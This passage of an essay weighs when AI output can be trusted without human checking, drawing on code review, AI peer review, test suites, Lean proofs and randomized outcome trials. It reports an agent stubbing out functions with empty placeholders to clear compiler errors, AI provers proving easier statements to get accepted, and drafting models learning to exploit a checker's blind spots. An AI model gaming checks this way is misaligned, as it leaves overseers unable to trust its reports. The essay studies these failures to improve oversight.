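Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, is meant to control reviewers' workload without anyone judging the content of a submission. An institution would first cap the total hours its reviewers spend on submissions each week. It would then score each submission on features a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references. To calculate the score, it would divide each count by the median for past submissions in the field, raise any result below 1 to 1, and multiply the results. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of pages but below-median numbers of claims and references scores 10.

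Most submissions would go straight into the queue. A person who exceeded a set number of submissions, or whose submission scored above a threshold, would first have to give up some time. In Naito's illustration, the submitter waits at an office that checks her identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of her score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold would mean 16 hours. Naito chose time over money because a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other people.

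The waiting would discourage someone who files thousands of speculative applications that are each worth little, but it wouldn't stop valuable ones. If a submission is worth $10,000 and the person who waits earns $30 an hour, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a submission at twice the threshold. Companies could also hire people to wait. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting scheme as it stands, and presents it only to show that such a mechanism is possible.

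Naito then compared Flow-by-Flow with hiring and training alone in 100,000 simulations. Load exceeded capacity after a median of eight years with the scheme and five without it. No institution has tried the scheme, so Naito had to assume how well the score would work and for how long. If applicants learned to game the score within about six years, the scheme outperformed hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the simulations. They might learn to do so much sooner, since AI can already compress a 30-page document to 15 on request. A simple limit on the number of submissions did better, keeping load within capacity for all 30 simulated years when the time per submission didn't grow.

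All of these limits reduce some people's access. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled, live far from an office or can't afford to lose a day's pay. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the amount of science that enters the record to moderators' time rather than to how much science people are doing. She adds that rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month. SocArXiv's pause affected researchers who study AI, however good their work was. A limit that suits a journal would be hard to justify in a court, where people have a right to be heard.

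Doing nothing is also unfair, because it favours people who are already established. Naito argues that overloaded reviewers fall back on signals such as reputation and affiliation, and employers in the cover-letter study began relying more on applicants' work history. An explicit limit at least lets those who lose out see the rule and challenge it.

### Why a firm might choose not to check

The law firm can keep its volume within its review capacity, but it may not. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies will increasingly find it profitable to use AI output that nobody has verified. Producing work with AI keeps getting cheaper as computing improves, but verifying it takes human time, so that cost barely falls. They observe that AI first became popular for things a person could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As AI takes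 on longer tasks, more of the work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

A law firm can make more money by skipping checks even when checking would prevent losses greater than its cost. Suppose checking a summary takes 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, which costs the firm $40, and a missed error costs $6,000. If 2% of summaries contain an error and checking catches 70% of them, it prevents an average loss of $84 per summary. But most of that loss falls on the client. If clients can recover only a tenth of their losses from the firm, checking saves the firm just $8.40. The firm has a financial reason to check only if it bears at least 48% of the loss. A competitor that doesn't check can also charge less, and clients can't easily tell which firms check.

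Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their unverified output causes. These rules would work best where people discover errors quickly. A client may notice a missing termination right so late that it doesn't connect the loss to an unread summary.

The argument is theoretical, and the institutions described above have mostly behaved differently. arXiv and SocArXiv restricted what they accepted, and ICLR recruited more reviewers. But neither archive earns more by accepting more papers, so they are weak evidence of what a business would do.

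### Where will the next reviewers come from?

People usually learn to review work by doing it first. If AI writes the summaries that junior lawyers used to write, fewer juniors will learn what a good summary looks like. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the Missing Junior Loop. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

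In Gan's model, hiring fewer juniors reduces the number of reviewers slowly. His illustrative scenario has 3.3% of senior staff leaving each year. Suppose a profession has 10,000 reviewers, needs eight years to train one, and halves its intake of juniors. The number of reviewers stays the same for the first eight years. It then falls towards 5,000, but takes another 21 years to reach 7,500. If the review load grew 30% a year, it would exceed capacity long before that. The shortage of juniors matters mainly because it makes it harder to keep adding reviewers, which is already only a temporary remedy.

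The evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring is suggestive but disputed. Gan cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that were recruiting people to introduce generative AI, while senior employment showed no similar change. But Lambert and Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply once they account for remote work, which is common in the same occupations. Gan also tested for an effect on young workers and found none, but the data left out hiring, where the other researchers saw the change.

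Reviewers may also become less skilled, but Gan says that nobody can test this yet because the people who started work after 2022 aren't senior. The existing evidence is mixed. The 19 Polish doctors described earlier found adenomas in about a fifth fewer of their unaided examinations after their centres introduced AI. If the law firm's lawyers lost the same proportion of their skill, their catch rate would fall from 85% to about 67%, below the 77% they need. The loss would probably affect the most valuable part of their review, listing the termination rights before they open the AI's draft, because they do that part without help.

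In Fan and Chang's experiment, students who had practised evaluating and revising complete AI drafts later caught more errors than students who had practised writing without AI. This suggests that juniors can learn to review partly by reviewing, as long as someone tells them what they missed. But the students practised for only four weeks, and nobody knows whether the result would hold over an eight-year legal apprenticeship.

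The firm could protect itself by having juniors write 5% of its summaries by hand. At two hours per summary, 45 summaries a week would take three juniors 30 hours each. Checking those summaries would also give the firm the human error rate it needs to set its limit.

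## Can AI reviewers, tests or formal proofs do the checking?

In Gan's model, an organisation whose computers do all the checking never runs out of reviewers, however much it produces. AI reviewers, software tests and formal proofs can each do some of the checking, and most of it for certain tasks. But people still have to catch what an AI reviewer misses, decide what the tests should require, and confirm that a proved statement means what its author intended.

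### How OpenAI's code reviewer works

At OpenAI, an AI model reviews every change engineers propose to the company's software. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they built it.

Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the edited lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. That made them fast, but an edit can look correct by itself and still break another part of the program. OpenAI's reviewer can search the project's entire code and run it to check a suspected problem. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review helped further.

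They also had to choose between *precision*, the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, and *recall*, which is another name for the catch rate. They gave up some recall for precision, because engineers tend to bypass a noisy tool. In their view, a comment is worth making only if:

P × saving from a fix − cost of checking the comment − (1 − P) × harm from a false alarm > 0

Here P is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose the law firm had a similar tool for contract summaries, and that a correct warning prevents a $6,000 loss, checking any warning takes $4 of a lawyer's time, and a false alarm does another $4 of harm. A warning would then be worth raising even if it had only a one in 750 chance of being right. The firm should therefore accept many more false alarms than OpenAI's tool produces, up to the point where its lawyers start ignoring the warnings. OpenAI favours recall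 in the automated checks it uses to train models, where false alarms don't waste an engineer's time.

### What the acceptance figures show

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

The share of comments that authors act on is weak evidence of how many bugs an AI reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer leaves one comment on each of 360 out of 1,000 AI-written changes, and authors act on about 166 of those comments, or 46%. If those 166 changes contained the only bugs, the reviewer caught them all. If another 166 changes contained bugs that nobody noticed, it caught half, but the acceptance rate is still 46%. Authors may also accept a needless suggestion or ignore a correct warning.

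Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, but only on problems that people had already confirmed, so the test couldn't include bugs that everyone had missed. The AI reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computing that the coding agent had used to write the code, though it found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code. The researchers also report that fewer changes needed bug fixes later. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns errors that got past review, but they give no figures for it. They warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

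An earlier OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Reviewers working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT alone, but were no more thorough. The test used short pieces of code, and the planted bugs differed from those AI makes naturally.

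### AI reviews of scientific papers

The most detailed comparison of AI and human reviewers outside software is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some reviews came from the journals' own referees and others from three AI models, which could open the papers' data and code. The scientists rated each of 2,960 criticisms on whether it was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence.

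| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Each paper's worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best referee, but their correct ones were more often important. Each model could raise at most five points per paper, while the average referee raised about nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap for the AI, but it may also have raised the models' scores, since a reviewer limited to five points has a reason to leave out trivial ones.

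The scientists praised the models for doing tedious work such as reading the submitted code. One admitted to not regularly reading it because it takes so long. The models were weaker at judging what a field considers normal, and they sometimes reported that something was missing when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, although the paper explained the correction in an equation and seven lines of text.

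These results don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the 82 papers contained. The closest measure is the share of the referees' best criticisms that the AI models also made. The three models together made 59% of those criticisms, so a journal that replaced its referees with these models would lose about two-fifths of the most useful human comments. But about a quarter of the models' points were ones no referee had made, and 82% of those were correct.

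Asking an AI reviewer for more comments may help. In a later test, GPT-5.4 was again allowed up to five comments. It found only 27% of the referees' best points, although 94% of its comments were correct, significant and well supported. When it was allowed up to 15 comments, it found 42% of those points, and its precision did not fall.

### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Three AI reviewers approving a summary does not amount to three separate checks, because AI models learn from similar data and often notice and overlook the same things. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers, 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, versus about 3% of the human pairs.

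In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short programs and asked AI models to review them, five times per program. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. Zietsman then tested code that was wrong only under the conventions of a particular industry. Claude always found these bugs when the code contained a clue. But it never found the bug that broke a convention for estimating interest rates, because the code looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know the convention.

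The third experiment used four models from three companies as reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each one found the bug.

| Rule that the program broke | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the trading day for gas begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
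| The check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex each caught the same three of these bugs, or 60%, so the second reviewer added nothing. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have caught 84% together. All four reviewers together caught 80%, compared with about 98% if their mistakes had been independent. On the fuel rule, Claude stated in all five runs that the wrong values were correct.

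Five bugs are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Zietsman chose obscure rules on purpose. His scripted tests, one for each bug, caught all five, but he wrote them knowing what he had planted. Still, the experiments clearly show why adding AI reviewers can fail, since extra reviewers don't help if none of them knows the rule.

An AI reviewer may also overrate work that resembles its own. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried recent models on tasks drawn from the group's own work, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

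The best remedy is to give the reviewer the rule. Zietsman discovered this by accident when his first descriptions of the industry programs stated the correct convention and Claude compared the code with the description. At the law firm, an AI reviewer that has the contract can check a notice period against it. But suppose a client wants to be told about any contract that renews automatically for more than a year. That policy isn't in the contract or in any model's training data, so AI reviewers, however many there are, won't notice when a summary ignores it unless someone at the firm writes it down for them.

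### How tests let one engineer supervise half a million lines

A software test automatically runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A large set of tests can check far more code than anyone could read.

Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. It suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many of which another language, Rust, prevents automatically. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used Claude to translate the whole program in 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.) The work had four main stages:

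1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust.
2. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies had instructions to assume that the code was wrong, and they didn't see the first copy's reasoning.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new program from compiling.
4. They then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

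The change added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work just to read it. The tests made more than a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version as they had on the Zig one, and most of the correct results were already known from the old program.

Sumner still confirmed that the tests were really running, watched the agents' output for problems, and compared much of the new code with the old himself. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. At one point, Claude got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders instead of fixing them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

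The new version passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a line of code did useful work inside a kind of safety check that Rust removes from the version users download, so that work was lost there, while the debugging version kept working. Another cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A third added a stray letter to package names on the screen.

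Each of these mistakes affected a situation that the tests didn't cover. The tests also missed bugs in the old version. Sumner counts 128 that the new version fixes, and the old one presumably passed most of the same tests. His team has since fed Bun's parsers automatically generated input 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. This kind of testing covers cases that nobody thought of, but it mainly finds crashes and wouldn't detect a wrong letter on the screen.

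Tests also can't catch a wrong specification because, as Zietsman points out, they will confirm the wrong behaviour it describes. The Bun port largely avoided this problem because its aim was to copy an existing program, but most work has no earlier version to copy.

The law firm could automate a few tests with a simple program that checks whether every clause the AI quotes appears word for word in the contract, and whether every date and fee in the summary appears in the quoted clause. The program would reject a summary that gives a notice period of 90 days if the quoted clause specifies 60. But it would accept a summary that takes "90 days" from the clause on late payment and presents it as the notice period, and it wouldn't detect a termination right omitted from the summary.

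### How Lean checks a proof

A proof can cover every case, including those that tests never try. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its *kernel* is the part that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first defines an even number as a number equal to 2k for some whole number k. The sum of two such numbers, 2j and 2k, is 2(j + k), which fits the definition. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

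However, the kernel can't check whether the definition is right. If someone mistyped the 2 as a 1, every whole number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that three is even.

Authors can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof or by adding *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) uses an axiom that lets an author assume any statement. This was a sensible way to skip the proofs, because van Doorn only wanted to state a famous theorem in Lean. In a finished proof, the same axiom would make the kernel's check useless. A reader therefore needs to check which axioms a proof uses.

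### The classification of finite simple groups

The theorem that van Doorn stated is the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

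In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. At 500 lines an hour, one person working full time would need about 41 years to read them.

The kernel has checked every logical step, so people need to read only the final statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms. In Van Doorn's version, the statement takes a few lines and says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several kinds. But one of those kinds consists of 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs its own definition. A mistake in one of those definitions would leave a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

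The work also showed how much human reviewers had missed. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, as well as many minor errors. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route. The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, but its published proof was wrong.

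### Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

Checking the statement matters more when an AI has written it, because an AI trying to get a proof accepted can succeed by proving something easier. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals, even though Lean's kernel has checked the proofs.

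Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in the autumn, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. That code is important evidence that a paper is correct, but readers should test it first if an AI wrote it, and in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. OpenAI had to retract three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, so those papers were not necessarily safer to rely on.

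Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may give no confidence in the written proof it came from, because the AI can change the argument during translation until Lean accepts it. They give several examples, including OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They say the Lean version of that proof does not correspond to the written one.

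If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if the written argument has a hole. Such a hole matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But that result concerns all possible texts, and a specialist can often check one short statement in an afternoon.

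Formal proof can do little for the law firm. Lean could confirm that a contract ending on 31 December with 60 days' notice has a notice deadline of 1 November. A lawyer would still have to decide which clause sets the notice period, and a proof can't rule out important omissions because no one has formally defined what counts as one.

### Who checks the checker?

Automated checkers can be wrong too. If every checker needs another one to check it, the checking never ends.

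People can trust a checker without rechecking each result if they measure its errors once, on cases where they know the answers, and then audit a sample of its decisions. This works as long as the task stays much the same.

Lean is the easiest case, because many proofs rely on the same kernel and any effort to examine it benefits them all. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a false statement through. After fixing such a bug, people can recheck existing proofs. The kernel's rules also rest on assumptions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets is too. Mathematicians have to accept something like this without proof, but they only have to consider it once.

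An AI checker makes many more mistakes, so measuring them matters more. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and find out how often reviewers made the same point. They tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others.

Only about 3% of the human pairs really matched, so even with an error rate of 3.2%, roughly half of the matches that GPT-5.4 found among them must have been false. Kim and colleagues removed this distortion with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula that the law firm could use for its audits. But the correction depends on a small test, since the published rates imply that the 3.2% came from three mistakes in about 94 pairs. With two more mistakes, the estimated overlap between human reviewers would have been about 1% instead of 3%.

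The law firm can run a much larger test on an AI reviewer. The tool doesn't get tired and the firm doesn't have to disguise the planted errors, so it could run several thousand overnight. It should also measure false alarms, since the AI reviewer in Zhou's astrophysics experiment caught almost every planted defect but rejected most of the clean work.

The measurements stop being reliable when the task changes, so the firm should retest the tool whenever it would retest its lawyers. The most worrying change is when a developer trains the drafting AI to pass the check, because the AI may learn to exploit what the checker misses. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code, but they admit they have no clean way to measure it. Regular audits by people who don't see the checker's verdict would help, as they would for Meta's RADAR.

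### Testing the lawyer and the tool together

A tool that catches many errors doesn't necessarily raise the share of errors the firm catches overall. In the firm's first test, its lawyers caught 70% of planted errors, short of the 77% they needed. Suppose the firm then buys an AI reviewer that flags 60% of the wrong summaries. The lawyers confirm 95% of those flags, so the firm catches 57% of all errors from these flags. Whether the total reaches 77% depends on how many unflagged errors the lawyers find.

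| Share of unflagged errors that lawyers catch | Share of all errors caught | Does the firm pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | Yes |
| 50% | 77% | Barely |
| 39% | 73% | No |
| 30% | 69% | No, and it did better without the tool |

The lawyers could easily do worse than 70% on the unflagged errors, because the tool will already have found many of the obvious ones and the lawyers may be reassured when they see no flag. The 39% in the table is the share of cancers missed by the AI that mammogram readers caught in the Nottingham study.

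The firm should therefore test its lawyers at their normal pace, with the tool's flags on the screen, and apply the threshold to the combined result. If it plants 100 errors at random, the tool will miss only about 40, which is too few to measure well how often the lawyers catch the errors it misses, the most important rate. It would be better to plant 100 errors that the tool flags and 100 that it misses, then weight the two catch rates by 60% and 40%.

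The same threshold applies if the firm wants to leave out the lawyer. With a catch rate of 60% and 5% false alarms, the tool alone would leave serious errors in about 0.85% of the accepted summaries, well above the 0.5% limit. To replace the lawyer, it would have to catch at least 77% of serious errors by itself, including the missing termination rights.

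## When is it reasonable to use outputs that no one can check individually?

An organisation can reasonably use outputs that no one can check individually when it can measure the results of the whole procedure, in enough cases and soon enough to stop before the AI does much harm. A large Swedish trial of breast screening produced such evidence for an AI whose reasoning nobody checked. For some other tasks, such as arguing that a new type of chemical plant is safe, nobody could gather such evidence in time.

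### The case against the gate

A verifiability threshold can keep out an AI that makes fewer errors than the people it would replace. The law firm failed its first test because 0.64% of accepted summaries would still contain a serious error, above its 0.5% limit. Suppose it goes back to summaries that junior lawyers write and a partner signs, and 1.5% of those contain a serious error. About 14 of every 900 summaries that reach clients would then contain a serious error instead of six, and the firm wouldn't notice because it has never tested its junior lawyers.

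The gate requires proof that somebody else would catch an AI's mistakes, a test that few people face. Konrad and colleagues point out that a surgeon can practise although nobody understands the mental process behind each of her decisions. She passes exams, trains under supervision, answers for malpractice and can lose her licence, but she never had to provide that proof.

Adding a reviewer can also make the results worse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued this about doctors in *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues partly blame people's tendency, strongest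 among highly trained experts, to overrule an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose an AI gets a share p of diagnoses wrong. A doctor corrects a share d of the wrong ones, but she also replaces a share c of the correct ones with something wrong. Then:

final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

She improves on the AI only if c is less than pd/(1 − p). If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and she corrects half of its mistakes, she must spoil less than 12.5% of its correct answers. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. The law firm is in a better position because when a lawyer wrongly rejects a summary, someone usually just looks at it again.

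The medical evidence is weaker than the essay's headline suggests. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another, the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better. Two of the essay's four authors also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

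Average error rates can also mislead. An AI that makes no mistakes for 99 weeks and then gets 540 of the firm's 900 summaries wrong in the 100th has an average error rate of 0.6%, well below the juniors' 1.5%. The firm could probably apologise to the 14 or so clients affected by the juniors' errors each week, but it might not survive 540 wrong summaries in one week.

Still, the basic objection is right. An organisation that refuses an AI without measuring the alternative doesn't know whether it has protected anyone.

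### Testing the procedure instead of the output

If reviewers can't check individual outputs, an organisation may still be able to validate the whole procedure, including the AI, the people who use it and the rules they follow. It does this by comparing outcomes under the new procedure with those under the old one, ideally with cases assigned to each at random.

Unlike a catch rate, a comparison of outcomes doesn't require anyone to know which outputs are wrong. For example, a court can't find out whether a particular detained defendant would have reoffended, but it could randomly give some judges an algorithm's advice and compare how many people each group detained and how many crimes followed.

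One trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite tested a voice-based AI for adjusting insulin without needing anyone to decide whether each suggested dose was right. Patients with type 2 diabetes who used the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted their insulin.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial mentioned earlier, in which radiologists with AI found more cancers, is a much larger example. The team randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

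In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. That works out to 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports nearly the same reduction in reading workload, 44.3%, from the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

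The main question was whether the new procedure missed more cancers, so the team counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Readers overlooked some of these cancers, while others grew quickly after a normal mammogram.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
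| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the team had decided to accept the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

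The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant. However, the rates in the table imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement came from finding extra cancers. Some of those might have grown too slowly to ever harm anyone, in which case finding them did no good. This explanation is less likely because the improvement appeared for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

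So the trial is good evidence that this procedure finds more cancers with just over half the reading and doesn't cause a large rise in missed cancers, and nobody had to verify why the software gave any woman a low score.

The Swedish result doesn't show that the software can work alone, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%. A hospital with different software or different rules for the second reading also can't assume that the first result will apply to it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the improvements depend on the tool and on how a clinic uses it.

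### Does it matter if nobody knows why it works?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts treatments nobody can explain, as long as trials show they help. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Doctors have seriously harmed patients by acting on plausible but false explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they believed that taking out more would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that if doctors choose a less accurate AI because they can understand it, patients will suffer missed diagnoses and needless tests. He would have regulators approve an AI only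 after a trial against standard care, and only for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

Critics of this argument sometimes cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. London replies that the model predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the hospital would need to validate the decision it meant to make with the score.

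That reply works in principle, but researchers spotted the danger by looking at how the model ranked one group of patients, whereas a trial would have revealed it when patients died. Understanding a system can therefore prevent harm before a trial starts, even if it can't replace the trial.

Extending the argument from drugs to AI raises other problems. Developers can change an AI overnight, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same. The Swedish team enrolled its last patient in December 2022 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026, when a hospital might well be buying a newer version. Defenders of interpretable AI add that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use its outputs well. That is a good objection to approving an AI on accuracy alone, but a much weaker one to approving it based on a trial like the Swedish one, which included the radiologists.

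Good average results are also not enough for someone who has lost a right or an opportunity. A person who is refused a loan wants to know why and to be able to challenge the reason. Konrad and colleagues put credit, hiring and criminal justice in a separate class because those decisions need both statistics and institutions that hear appeals.

A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, takes a middle position. It advises against autonomous systems that lack explanations, but not against all medical AI that lacks them. London's argument is strong where trials are routine, but it depends on trial evidence, so citing aspirin does not justify using an untested AI.

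### What outcome evidence needs

Outcomes can stand in for individual checks only if five conditions hold:

- **Visible outcomes:** the organisation finds out what happened, including when the AI's advice was bad.
- **Short delay:** it finds out before it has made thousands more decisions in the same way.
- **Many similar cases:** there are enough of them to tell a real difference from luck.
- **A stable system:** the AI and the way people use it stay the same during the test and afterwards.
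- **Bounded harm:** the organisation can repair or absorb the worst single failure.

The law firm's summaries fail the first two, since a client may not discover a missing termination right for years. The firm therefore has to measure how well its reviewers catch errors.

Predicting which patients will miss a hospital appointment meets all five. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 appointments a week and enough staff to phone 500 patients with a reminder. Nobody can check a prediction that a particular patient won't turn up, especially since the phone call may change what she does. So the hospital randomly splits the appointments in half. The AI chooses 250 patients to call from one half, and staff choose 250 from the other.

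After eight weeks, each half contains 20,000 appointments. If patients missed 8% of them in the staff's half and 7% in the AI's, the difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.5. The hospital learns the outcome on the day of each appointment, and a bad choice leaves one slot empty. It should still check the results for separate groups of patients, because the overall rate could improve while patients who speak little English miss more appointments than before. It could also let staff keep choosing for a small random share of appointments, to find out whether the AI's advantage disappears.

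Suppose an AI writes the *safety case* for a new type of chemical plant. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a facility is safe enough to operate. The regulator wants less than one major leak per 10,000 years of operation. If ten of these plants run for 20 years each without a major leak, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% a year, 150 times the limit. It would take 30,000 plant-years without a major leak to show from outcomes alone that the plants meet the limit, and the first major leak could kill people.

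The AI's good record on older plants wouldn't help much either, because a new design can fail in ways that the old ones couldn't. Engineers can test some parts of the case separately, for example by opening a relief valve thousands of times or recalculating the pressures with independent software. But someone still has to verify the argument that connects the parts, such as the claim that one flood can't disable both the main cooling system and its backup. If nobody can, the regulator has no good grounds for approving the plant.

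### Can anyone validate a whole AI system?

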